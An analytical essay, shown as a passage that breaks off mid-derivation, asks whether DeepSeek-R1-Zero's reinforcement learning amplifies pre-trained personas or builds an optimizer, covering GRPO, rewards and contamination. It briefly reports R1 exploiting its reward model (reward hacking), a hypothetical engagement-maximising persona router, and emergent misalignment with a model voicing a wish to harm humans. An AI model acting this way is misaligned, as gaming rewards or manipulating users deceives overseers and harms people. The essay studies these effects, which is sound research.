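# DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a test of what reinforcement learning makes of a language model with little persona training

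## The question R1-Zero is used to answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The model writes a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before it answers a problem in mathematics, programming or logic. Developers usually begin training a model to reason this way by having it imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that step. It started with a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers in a fixed format.

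People use R1-Zero as a test case in a dispute about how reward changes a language model. One view is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and that rewarding correct answers makes it more often imitate those who tend to be right. The other is that enough reward builds problem-solving machinery that doesn't imitate anyone. An ordinary chatbot is a poor test because its developers deliberately trained it to have a character.

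### From text prediction to a chat assistant

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces a continuation. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large collection of books, web pages, code and other documents. This phase is usually called pre-training.

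Predicting how a text continues can require arithmetic or an understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of each. In the first, a document opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires the multiplication algorithm. In the second, a character named Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. What happens next depends on what each of them wants and knows, so a good predictor needs some model of both people.

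A base model does not reliably answer a question. It may instead continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. A simple remedy is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. Developers then use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For chat models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer.

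DeepSeek's finished model, R1, shows how much character training a model can receive. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process" for R1 to imitate. For a later stage, it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of compared answers and another for harmlessness on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1's second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

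*Zero-RL* is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. R1-Zero's training used an *outcome reward*, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps leading to it. A program compares the number in the answer box with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against tests. Two responses with the same correct number earn the same accuracy reward, even if one explains its steps clearly and the other is otherwise gibberish.

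### Language models as simulators of characters

The idea that a language model simulates characters took its best-known form in *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted in September 2022. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imaginary AIs into agents, genies and oracles. In Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, the example agent sets out to stop global warming on its own, the genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to and then waits, and the oracle only answers questions about the climate. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's text predictor, was none of these. As Nathan Lambert summarizes the essay in his course slides, a base model is a simulator of its training distribution, and the characters in its output are *simulacra*. The simulator doesn't favor any simulacrum's goals, so it will write both a detective and a murderer in the same scene.

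Marks and colleagues call such a character a *persona*, meaning one that a model can simulate because it learned to predict text by or about characters of that kind. Their persona selection model extends the simulator view to chatbots. The full statement in *The persona selection model* starts from a distribution over personas, which a model acquires in pre-training. That distribution contains many guesses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Training on an episode in which the Assistant gives answer *y* to prompt *x* then works as evidence about which guess is right. In symbols, with *p* standing for a persona:

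$$P(p \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p)$$

In this idealized account, fine-tuning on an answer gives more weight to personas that would have given it and less to the others. The result is still a distribution over personas, so context can change which Assistant appears. One can predict the chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues think the strict claim that fine-tuning *is* conditioning in this sense is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

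Their best evidence is that models generalize from training in odd ways. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. The same group also found that training a model to insert vulnerabilities into code led it to express a wish to harm humans. Both results make sense if training a model on an answer makes it more likely to act like the sort of person who would give that answer. The bird result is more convincing, because careless programmers also write a lot of insecure code, so if the second model had stayed friendly, someone could have explained that with a persona too.

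The model is narrower than its name might suggest. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's behaviour, and they allow that post-training teaches new abilities. For instance, no persona in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, and on their account the language model learns that the Assistant knows it. A new skill in R1-Zero therefore does not by itself count against their view.

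### Shoggoth, router, operating system

If there is a character, is it the only thing in the model with goals? Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They describe a range of positions on where a chatbot's agency is located.

The view at one end is called the *shoggoth*, after the servant creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that developed minds of their own and rebelled. On this view, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The network could in principle take the mask off, so even a complete understanding of the Assistant would not be enough to predict the chatbot's behavior. People were already arguing about this in March 2023. RLHF Book's *Shoggoths* recounts an exchange on the forum LessWrong in which one writer asked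 why there should be a real shoggoth rather than "masks all the way down". Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something underneath has to do the acting. Both can be right, because whatever does the computing may not have goals of its own.

That possibility, the *operating system* view, is at the other end of the range. On this view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and every goal in its output belongs to a simulated persona. The engine doesn't puppet the Assistant, just as the laws of physics don't puppet people. In a relaxed version, post-training can add small non-agentic parts, such as a content filter.

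The *router* lies between them. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The network might learn several personas, keep estimating how bored the user is, and switch personas when the estimate gets high. The text at any given moment would still read as one persona's, and none of the personas would want to maximize engagement, but the switching would make the system as a whole tend towards it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude, to have a goal that anyone could guess from the training, and to break down in unfamiliar situations.

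They do not choose among these positions, and they say the observations they collected give little evidence either way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training may make AIs less persona-like.

### Two readings of R1-Zero

The *sharpened simulacrum* is the operating-system position applied to outcome reward. It holds that reward makes an already learned kind of writer more probable and adds no separate agent. A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could look like learning. On a set of contest problems, a base model writes like a careful solver 5% of the time and like a confident guesser 95% of the time. The careful solver gets 60% right and the guesser 10%, so overall accuracy is 12.5%. If we keep only the correct answers, the careful solver wrote 24% of them. Retraining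 the model to produce the two styles in those proportions raises accuracy to 22%. After two more rounds, the careful solver writes about 92% of the answers and accuracy is about 56%, although neither writer has improved at mathematics. Accuracy can never pass the careful solver's 60%, however long the training runs.

That ceiling applies to a strict version of the reading, in which only the proportions change. In a looser version, closer to what Marks and colleagues hold, the careful solver can also get better while remaining a recognizable kind of writer. The looser version is more plausible and harder to refute.

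The *character-free optimizer* reading is that reward builds goal-directed machinery that does not simulate any character. Reinforcement learning can certainly do this from scratch. Marks and colleagues point to networks that learned chess and Go without human games, and so had no character to imitate. R1-Zero started from a base model that could already simulate many characters, so this reading needs an explanation of how training would move the model away from simulating them.

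*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a forum reply to the persona selection model, argues that the simplest useful chain of thought needs circuits that propose different answers, write "wait" a few times and eventually stop, and compare the candidates with the question. According to the post, these circuits have nothing to do with personas, which only influence the answers the model proposes and the one it picks. The discussion under the post adds a mechanism by which training could favor new circuits. If a model reasons at about the level of a very clever human, some samples will by luck be better than anything in the training text, and others will be ordinary. The circuits that learned to predict people are more active on the ordinary samples, so rewarding the best ones shifts weight towards newer circuits. This is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, and the effect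 would have been weaker in R1-Zero than in a superhuman system, because human experts have published many solutions to contest problems. Another commenter accepted the new circuits but denied that they carry goals, arguing that reward strengthens both skill at the task and the traits of a focused, diligent character. Finding new circuits in R1-Zero would therefore not be enough to establish the optimizer reading, which also requires those circuits to carry goals.

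Silver and Sutton (2025) have a related expectation about capability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that AI will surpass human level by learning mainly from its own experience. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and that a system learning from experience could discover better ones, in "non-human languages". DeepSeek had a similar but milder hope. It skipped the demonstrations because it suspected that human reasoning patterns limit what a model will explore.

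If R1-Zero were a router, some simple mechanism would detect when a solution is going badly and switch from a solver's voice to a checker's. Each stretch of text would imitate somebody, and the switching would serve to increase reward.

### Why a model without demonstrations looks like a natural test

When an ordinary chatbot sounds like a thoughtful person, it may only be repeating its fine-tuning examples. R1-Zero had no such examples, so if it still shows a human-like character, the obvious source is the base model. If outcome reward tends to produce something alien, that should show first in a model that wasn't trained to keep a human style. *R1-Zero R1 results analysis*, from ARC Prize, the group behind a well-known reasoning benchmark, makes a related point. It calls R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because it removes the human bottleneck from training.

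The test is imperfect because DeepSeek's prompt still described a conversation between a "User" and an "Assistant". It also covers only one amount of reinforcement learning. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, another forum post, suggests that weak reinforcement learning may amplify existing personas while strong reinforcement learning breaks the persona frame altogether, and raises the question of where the change happens. If that is right, R1-Zero could fit the sharpened simulacrum perfectly while a later model with far more training fits the optimizer.

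### What each reading predicts

Persona explanations come easily after the fact, so it helps to write the predictions down before turning to the evidence.

| Evidence | Sharpened simulacrum | Character-free optimizer | Shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective wording ("wait") | Keeps its human surroundings; some of it is idle | Survives only where it helps get the answer | It occurs in the base model and grows more common if rechecking pays |
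| Legibility | Reasoning stays readable as somebody's thinking | Reasoning drifts towards private or compressed forms | Early reasoning is readable |
| New abilities | Strict version: nothing the base model could not reach in many tries | Solutions beyond the base model's reach | Higher accuracy on a single try; the looser simulacrum also allows new skills |
| Internal representations | The base model's persona features drive the behaviour | New circuits drive it; persona features sit idle | Most of the base model's features survive |
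| Behaviour off the rewarded tasks | A recognizable character, or plain base-model text | Reward-seeking habits with no stable character | Weak performance where no reward applied |

Some popular arguments fail because they rely on evidence in the shared column. For example, a rise in "wait" during training fits either reading, because reward can only reinforce what a model already produces now and then. Uses of "wait" that change nothing are more informative. People often write "wait" this way, so an imitator of people should too, whereas an optimizer under enough pressure should drop the habit.

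Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their persona model predicts readable reasoning. It does if the network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking, but it may not if the network treats it as scratch work for simulating the Assistant. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* takes unreadable reasoning as the clearest sign that reward does more than select personas, which is a fair argument against the plain form of the simulacrum reading. Readable reasoning is weaker evidence, because training may have stopped too early for anything stranger to develop.

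Features that survive the training are also weak evidence. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how language models encode emotion, found that simple classifiers read emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned ones, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But R1-Zero's training began from the base model's weights, so an optimizer built on top of them would probably keep those features as well. To tell the readings apart, an experimenter has to change a persona feature and see whether the problem-solving changes with it. R1-Zero could also help show where persona structure comes from, because it never had alignment training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located persona structure in an instruction-tuned model before any narrow fine-tuning, but could not settle whether pre-training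 or the later alignment training had put it there.

What R1-Zero does when it has no problem to solve is more informative than how well it writes essays, since poor essays show only that essays weren't rewarded. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, and the model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programming notebook file. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth, which should have goals outside the chat format too. The same test would work on R1-Zero, but it would not detect a router, because a router's text reads as some persona's wherever it is sampled. If a router can be detected at all, it would be from when the voice changes.

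## How R1-Zero was trained and what shaping remained

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also turned this base into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero had none of V3's post-training.

Training repeated a loop. A program put a question with a known answer into a fixed prompt, and the model wrote 16 answers. A checker scored them, and an update made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring ones.

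### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule it had introduced in an earlier project, DeepSeekMath. In that project, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces this history, treats starting from a base model instead as the new idea in R1-Zero.

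GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. DeepSeek also thinks this prediction is nearly impossible when answers are long, because the model may later discard what it has written.

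Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a question, and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

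Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless "wait" in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, and it discourages a clever step in a failed solution. Over many samples this should even out, since a useless habit appears in wrong answers about as often as in right ones, but nothing in the rule specifically removes the habit.

A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87; if 15 are correct, each gets +0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to reinforce, and the question contributes nothing to that step. The model therefore can't learn from a problem until it has solved it at least once itself, which is why the choice of base model matters so much. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.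 Neither improved meaningfully on contest mathematics, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

### The full objective

The advantage goes into a larger formula, which training tries to maximize. In the notation of *DeepSeek-R1*, slightly shortened, it is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

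$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o_i$ is one of the sampled answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older version that generated the answer. The two versions differ because DeepSeek generates 8,192 answers at a time and then uses them for 16 updates. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much the answer's probability has changed since it was generated, and clipping keeps the formula from rewarding ever larger increases in a good answer's probability based on one sample.

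DeepSeek does not report the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ for R1-Zero. It gives a value only for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, where it used 10. Values around 0.2 are common. With $\varepsilon = 10$, a correct answer can become eleven times as probable before clipping applies.

The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each answer DeepSeek estimates the distance as

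$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

This distance is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak. For instance, if an answer is a thousand times more probable than under the reference model, the distance is about 5.9 and the penalty about 0.006, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a correct answer in the example above.

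DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, because a model can move far from where it started over thousands of steps, and an old reference would hold it back. So after step 400, the objective tied R1-Zero loosely to a recent version of itself and no longer to V3-Base. If R1-Zero still resembles its base model at the end of training, the KL penalty is not a good explanation, at least not on its own.

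### Settings and scale

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers sampled per question | 16 |
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Answers per step | 512 |
| Steps | 10,400 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 |
| Reference model replaced | every 400 steps |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from step 8,200 |

Over the whole run, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. This took 512 Nvidia H800 chips roughly 198 hours, at a cost DeepSeek puts at $202,000. The base model had cost about $6 million to make, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the reinforcement learning cost about 3% as much as the pre-training. That seems little to spend on replacing everything a network has learned about imitating people, although cost is a crude measure of how much a network changes.

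The number of times the model trained on each question is less clear. DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through its training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions. But its list of reinforcement learning data has only about 80,000 questions with checkable answers, which would mean about four passes. DeepSeek does not explain the discrepancy.

### The rewards

The listed questions are 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all in Chinese or English. The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

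DeepSeek scored each answer by adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The accuracy reward is the outcome reward already described. The format reward goes to any answer that puts its reasoning between "think" tags. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model to train R1-Zero because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. This happened later when DeepSeek trained R1 with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Preventing this also requires retraining the reward model, which takes computing power and complicates the process.

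DeepSeek likewise rejected process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is even harder to judge automatically whether one is right.

DeepSeek made these decisions for engineering reasons, but they also make R1-Zero useful as a test of personas. A reward model trained on human preferences would have favored answers in a voice that the human judges liked. A program that checks answers gives a correct solution the same reward whether it is polite, rude or written in no recognizable voice. A process reward model would have been almost as bad for the test, since it would have pushed the reasoning towards steps that look right to whoever labelled the examples.

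### The scores

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. V3-Base scored 15.6% at the start of training. By the end, R1-Zero averaged 77.9% over 64 attempts at each problem. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among the 64 attempts, the score rose to 86.7%. This was level with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model from the same base, scored 39.2%.

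Most of the improvement came on hard problems. The MATH dataset sorts competition problems into five levels of difficulty. The model soon solved 90% to 95% of the problems on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gave the AIME score as 71.0%, and the revised version gives 77.9%. DeepSeek does not explain the change, but the most likely cause is the longer length limit. DeepSeek reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped when it doubled the limit at step 8,200, so the lower score may come from a version of the model saved before the jump. A later version of the model should also score differently on other tests. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%, but the scores on MATH and two programming benchmarks did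 not change, perhaps because DeepSeek did not run those tests again. The voting score also stayed at 86.7%, but this is 26 problems out of 30, and two versions of a model could easily tie.

The model could have memorized the AIME answers, since the exam took place early in 2024 and V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of about ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million documents in mathematics alone, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. It also used AIME as its main validation set when developing the method, so the score probably overstates the method's performance a little. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence that the improvement in problem-solving is real, whatever its cause, because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, higher than the finished R1's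 78.8%.

### The prompt

DeepSeek removed the demonstrations and preference judgements, which provide most of the persona shaping in a chat model. But a possible source of shaping remained, because all 5.3 million answers began from the same prompt, which includes characters.

The prompt template has fewer than sixty words. It sets up a conversation between a "User" who has a question and an "Assistant" whose job is to solve it. Before replying, the Assistant works through its reasoning "in the mind". The template then describes the tags, gives the question as the user's turn, and ends with the word "Assistant" and a colon, where the model starts writing. DeepSeek says that it deliberately limited the prompt to structure, without requiring reflection or recommending a strategy, because it hoped to see what the model would develop by itself.

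DeepSeek kept problem-solving advice out of the prompt, but the prompt still describes a character, an Assistant with a role, a person to serve and a mind to think in. It leaves out most of what developers usually add, such as a name, a manner, values and rules about what to refuse.

This short description changes what the base model does. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 problems from the MATH dataset with no prompt around them, and had another language model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. V3-Base answered least often of the six, so they call it "a nearly pure base model". It answered more often with DeepSeek's prompt, though their copy of the prompt also opened the reasoning section for the model, which may have helped. The prompt therefore had part of the effect that supervised fine-tuning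 has on a chat model, by framing the response as a helpful character's lines.

A thoughtful or assistant-like voice at the start of training is therefore very weak evidence for either reading of R1-Zero. Under both readings, a text predictor continuing a scene with a thinking Assistant should sound like one. Changes during training are more informative because the prompt stayed the same throughout. If the reasoning became more or less human-like over 10,400 steps, the prompt alone can't explain the change.

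There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can overcome a badly chosen prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the questions and 0.0% when DeepSeek's prompt was added. Reinforcement learning then restored the lost ability. The prompt therefore seems to affect a model's accuracy more before training than after it. The same may not be true of the voice of the reasoning, because the reward has no direct effect on voice, and a character that doesn't reduce accuracy can survive training because nothing selects against it.

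DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero tends to write "we" while solving a problem, or to avoid the first person altogether, which suggests that the prompt had only a weak influence. A single Assistant thinking in its own mind would more naturally write "I", as R1 often does after DeepSeek trained it on first-person examples. "We" is common in textbooks and lectures, so if R1-Zero is imitating somebody, the prompt's Assistant is perhaps not the best candidate.

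The cleanest way to check whether the Assistant in the prompt affected R1-Zero's reasoning style would be to repeat the training with a prompt that mentions nobody, such as the word "Problem", the question and the word "Solution". If the same style emerged, it would not depend on the Assistant. A simpler test, without retraining, would be to run R1-Zero both with and without the original prompt. A character that appears only with the prompt could be just the base model's response to those sixty words.

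### The think-then-answer format

The format reward shapes the model less than it appears to, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. When all 16 answers to a question use the tags correctly, they all get the same format reward, so subtracting the group average cancels it and leaves the advantages unchanged. The format reward affects training only when some answers in a group use the tags correctly and others don't, which should happen mostly early in training. After that, it matters only if some answers stop using the tags correctly.

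A separate reward for the tags isn't necessary to get a reasoning model out of a base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a table of open projects that followed DeepSeek's example, and two of the zero-RL models in it, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, were trained with only an accuracy reward.

The format reward mostly hides one kind of evidence. Because it fixes the order of reasoning and answer, we can't learn from R1-Zero whether training without this constraint would have produced the same order, or kept the reasoning separate from the answer at all. The required tags also label the reasoning as thought, which gives the base model another hint about what kind of text belongs there. But the format reward doesn't favor readable reasoning, since the model could have filled the space between the tags with private shorthand, or left it empty, and still received the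 full format reward.

### Answers by other chatbots in the pre-training data

The pre-training data is the most serious problem for the test. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (training text that developers generate with a model). But it noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not knowingly include such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

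Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the training data is unpublished. The statement is in the supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats it as the company's own disclosure, which adds no independent support. Subbarao Kambhampati, who refereed the paper, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). That fairly describes the disclosure of the algorithm, but the data matters most for working out where a persona came from. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the Nature paper, calls for structured documentation of training data and independent audits, which would help here.

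In January 2025, some researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 directly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied to the referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories had got good results from the recipe without such examples. This is a good argument that R1 could have reached its scores without copied examples, but it says less about the style of R1's reasoning, which such examples could have changed even if the recipe works without them.

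R1-Zero had no persona training of its own, but V3-Base had probably absorbed some of ChatGPT's persona, if only from web pages. By mid-2024, people had been pasting ChatGPT's answers into websites for a year and a half. OpenAI had used fine-tuning and human preferences to make ChatGPT polite and orderly, and it tended to work step by step. A base model that learns to predict pages containing its answers learns to imitate that character. DeepSeek's prompt introduces a conversation with an Assistant, and ChatGPT's manner is one of the obvious ways to continue it.

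R1-Zero can't show that human writing by itself gives rise to an assistant-like character, or that persona structure develops without any alignment training, because some of V3-Base's pre-training text came from models that had been through alignment training. This matters little for the dispute over whether R1-Zero is a sharpened simulacrum or a character-free optimizer. A persona that V3-Base learned from chatbot transcripts is still a persona it learned in pre-training, and one can still ask whether reward amplified it or built something else.

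### Reasoning text in the pre-training data

DeepSeek also says that V3-Base's data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and with it "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Most of this is presumably ordinary text such as worked solutions, forum threads and discussions of bugs, in which people sometimes stop and correct themselves. It would be odd to call that contamination. The sharpened simulacrum reading depends on such text being in the data, because it holds that reward makes the model more likely to write like the people who wrote it.

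V3-Base is unlikely to have been trained on transcripts from o1, because its knowledge ends in July 2024 and OpenAI announced o1 that September. The OpenAI answers on those web pages should therefore have come from ordinary chat models. If the training data had included o1's long chains of thought, full of checking and backtracking, R1-Zero's habits might be copies of what OpenAI's reinforcement learning had produced. Even a style that looks like a human persona could have started that way.

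As a control, DeepSeek gave Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, about 10,000 updates of the same kind of training. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On the AIME 2025 problems, which nobody had seen when the base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So reward can greatly improve a model's mathematics even when no reasoning model's transcripts were available to learn from.

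This rules out the worst version of the worry as far as accuracy goes, but DeepSeek reports only scores for the control, so we can't tell whether the small model also began to write like R1-Zero. The Qwen family is also a poor place to look for a base model free of chatbot text. Liu and colleagues point out that the next version, Qwen2.5-Math, had question-and-answer data from a chat model in its pre-training.

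DeepSeek's account of what the reasoning text did is close to the sharpened simulacrum. DeepSeek suggests that pre-training enabled V3-Base to produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning then selected and improved the good ones. Elsewhere in the same paper, DeepSeek credits the method with solutions "beyond mere imitation of human examples", which seems much closer to the optimizer. DeepSeek was explaining why its training method worked and didn't need to choose between the two, so neither remark is strong evidence.

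A cleaner experiment would start from a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that any assistant-like character it developed could not have come from ChatGPT. That text would still include human solutions and arguments, but almost none written by chatbots. The model would know less, though, and might at first solve too few problems for reinforcement learning to improve it.

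## Arguments from the training objective

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to maximize a formula, so we can work out what a model that maximized it perfectly would write. Its output would be V3-Base's with the wrong answers removed, which is close to what the sharpened simulacrum would write. Real training doesn't reach that maximum, and most of the theoretical dispute is about what it produces instead.

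### The ideal solution

Take a single question, and leave aside clipping and the standardizing of rewards. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)$ for the reference model's probability of giving answer $o$, $r(o)$ for the reward, and $\pi$ for any candidate model. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[r(o)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence in the last term is the average of $\log(\pi(o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o))$ over the candidate's own answers, which DeepSeek's per-answer distance estimates. To find the best candidate, define a new distribution

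$$p^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(o) = \beta \log(p^*(o)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $p^*$. This model gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, renormalized.

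Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $p^*$ is the posterior. They had in mind models trained on human preferences, for instance to avoid offensive text. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for such training, because the models stay fluent only insofar as they match a distribution. On their view, the result is a text predictor updated on some evidence, and "optimizer" would be a misleading name for it.

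### What a coefficient of 0.001 does

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{434}$, before renormalizing. Even if the base model solves a question only once in a thousand tries, the odds of a correct answer become about $2 \times 10^{431}$ to 1. The result is practically the base model conditioned on being correct.

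Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and proves that the ideal solution approaches it as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. He also gives a formula for the $\beta$ that would produce a chosen success rate. Taking a base model from 10% correct to 90% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.23, more than 200 times DeepSeek's value.

GRPO strengthens this effect because it standardizes the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the ideal solution for GRPO without clipping. In that solution, all correct answers to a question still share one multiplier, and all wrong answers share another. The advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by at least about 2 (the difference was 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31 when 4 of 16 answers were correct), so the exponent is at least 2,000 instead of 1,000. Adding the format reward changes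 only the condition, so an ideal R1-Zero would be V3-Base conditioned on answering correctly inside the required tags.

The filtered model is also fairly close to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base is minus the logarithm of the base model's success rate. For a question that the base model solves once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 10 bits. At V3-Base's starting AIME score of 15.6%, it would be 2.7 bits. A solution thousands of tokens long contains far more information, so conditioning on correctness determines little of how the solution is written.

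### How common "wait" should become

Since the probabilities of all correct answers are multiplied by the same factor, their ratios stay fixed. If V3-Base writes one correct solution three times as often as another, so does the ideal R1-Zero. The result also holds when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*.

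This limits how much a reflective marker can spread. Suppose a base model solves a question 10% of the time, and "wait" appears in 6% of its correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones, or 2.4% overall. In the ideal solution, "wait" appears in 6% of answers. That is 2.5 times the original rate, and longer training doesn't raise it further.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

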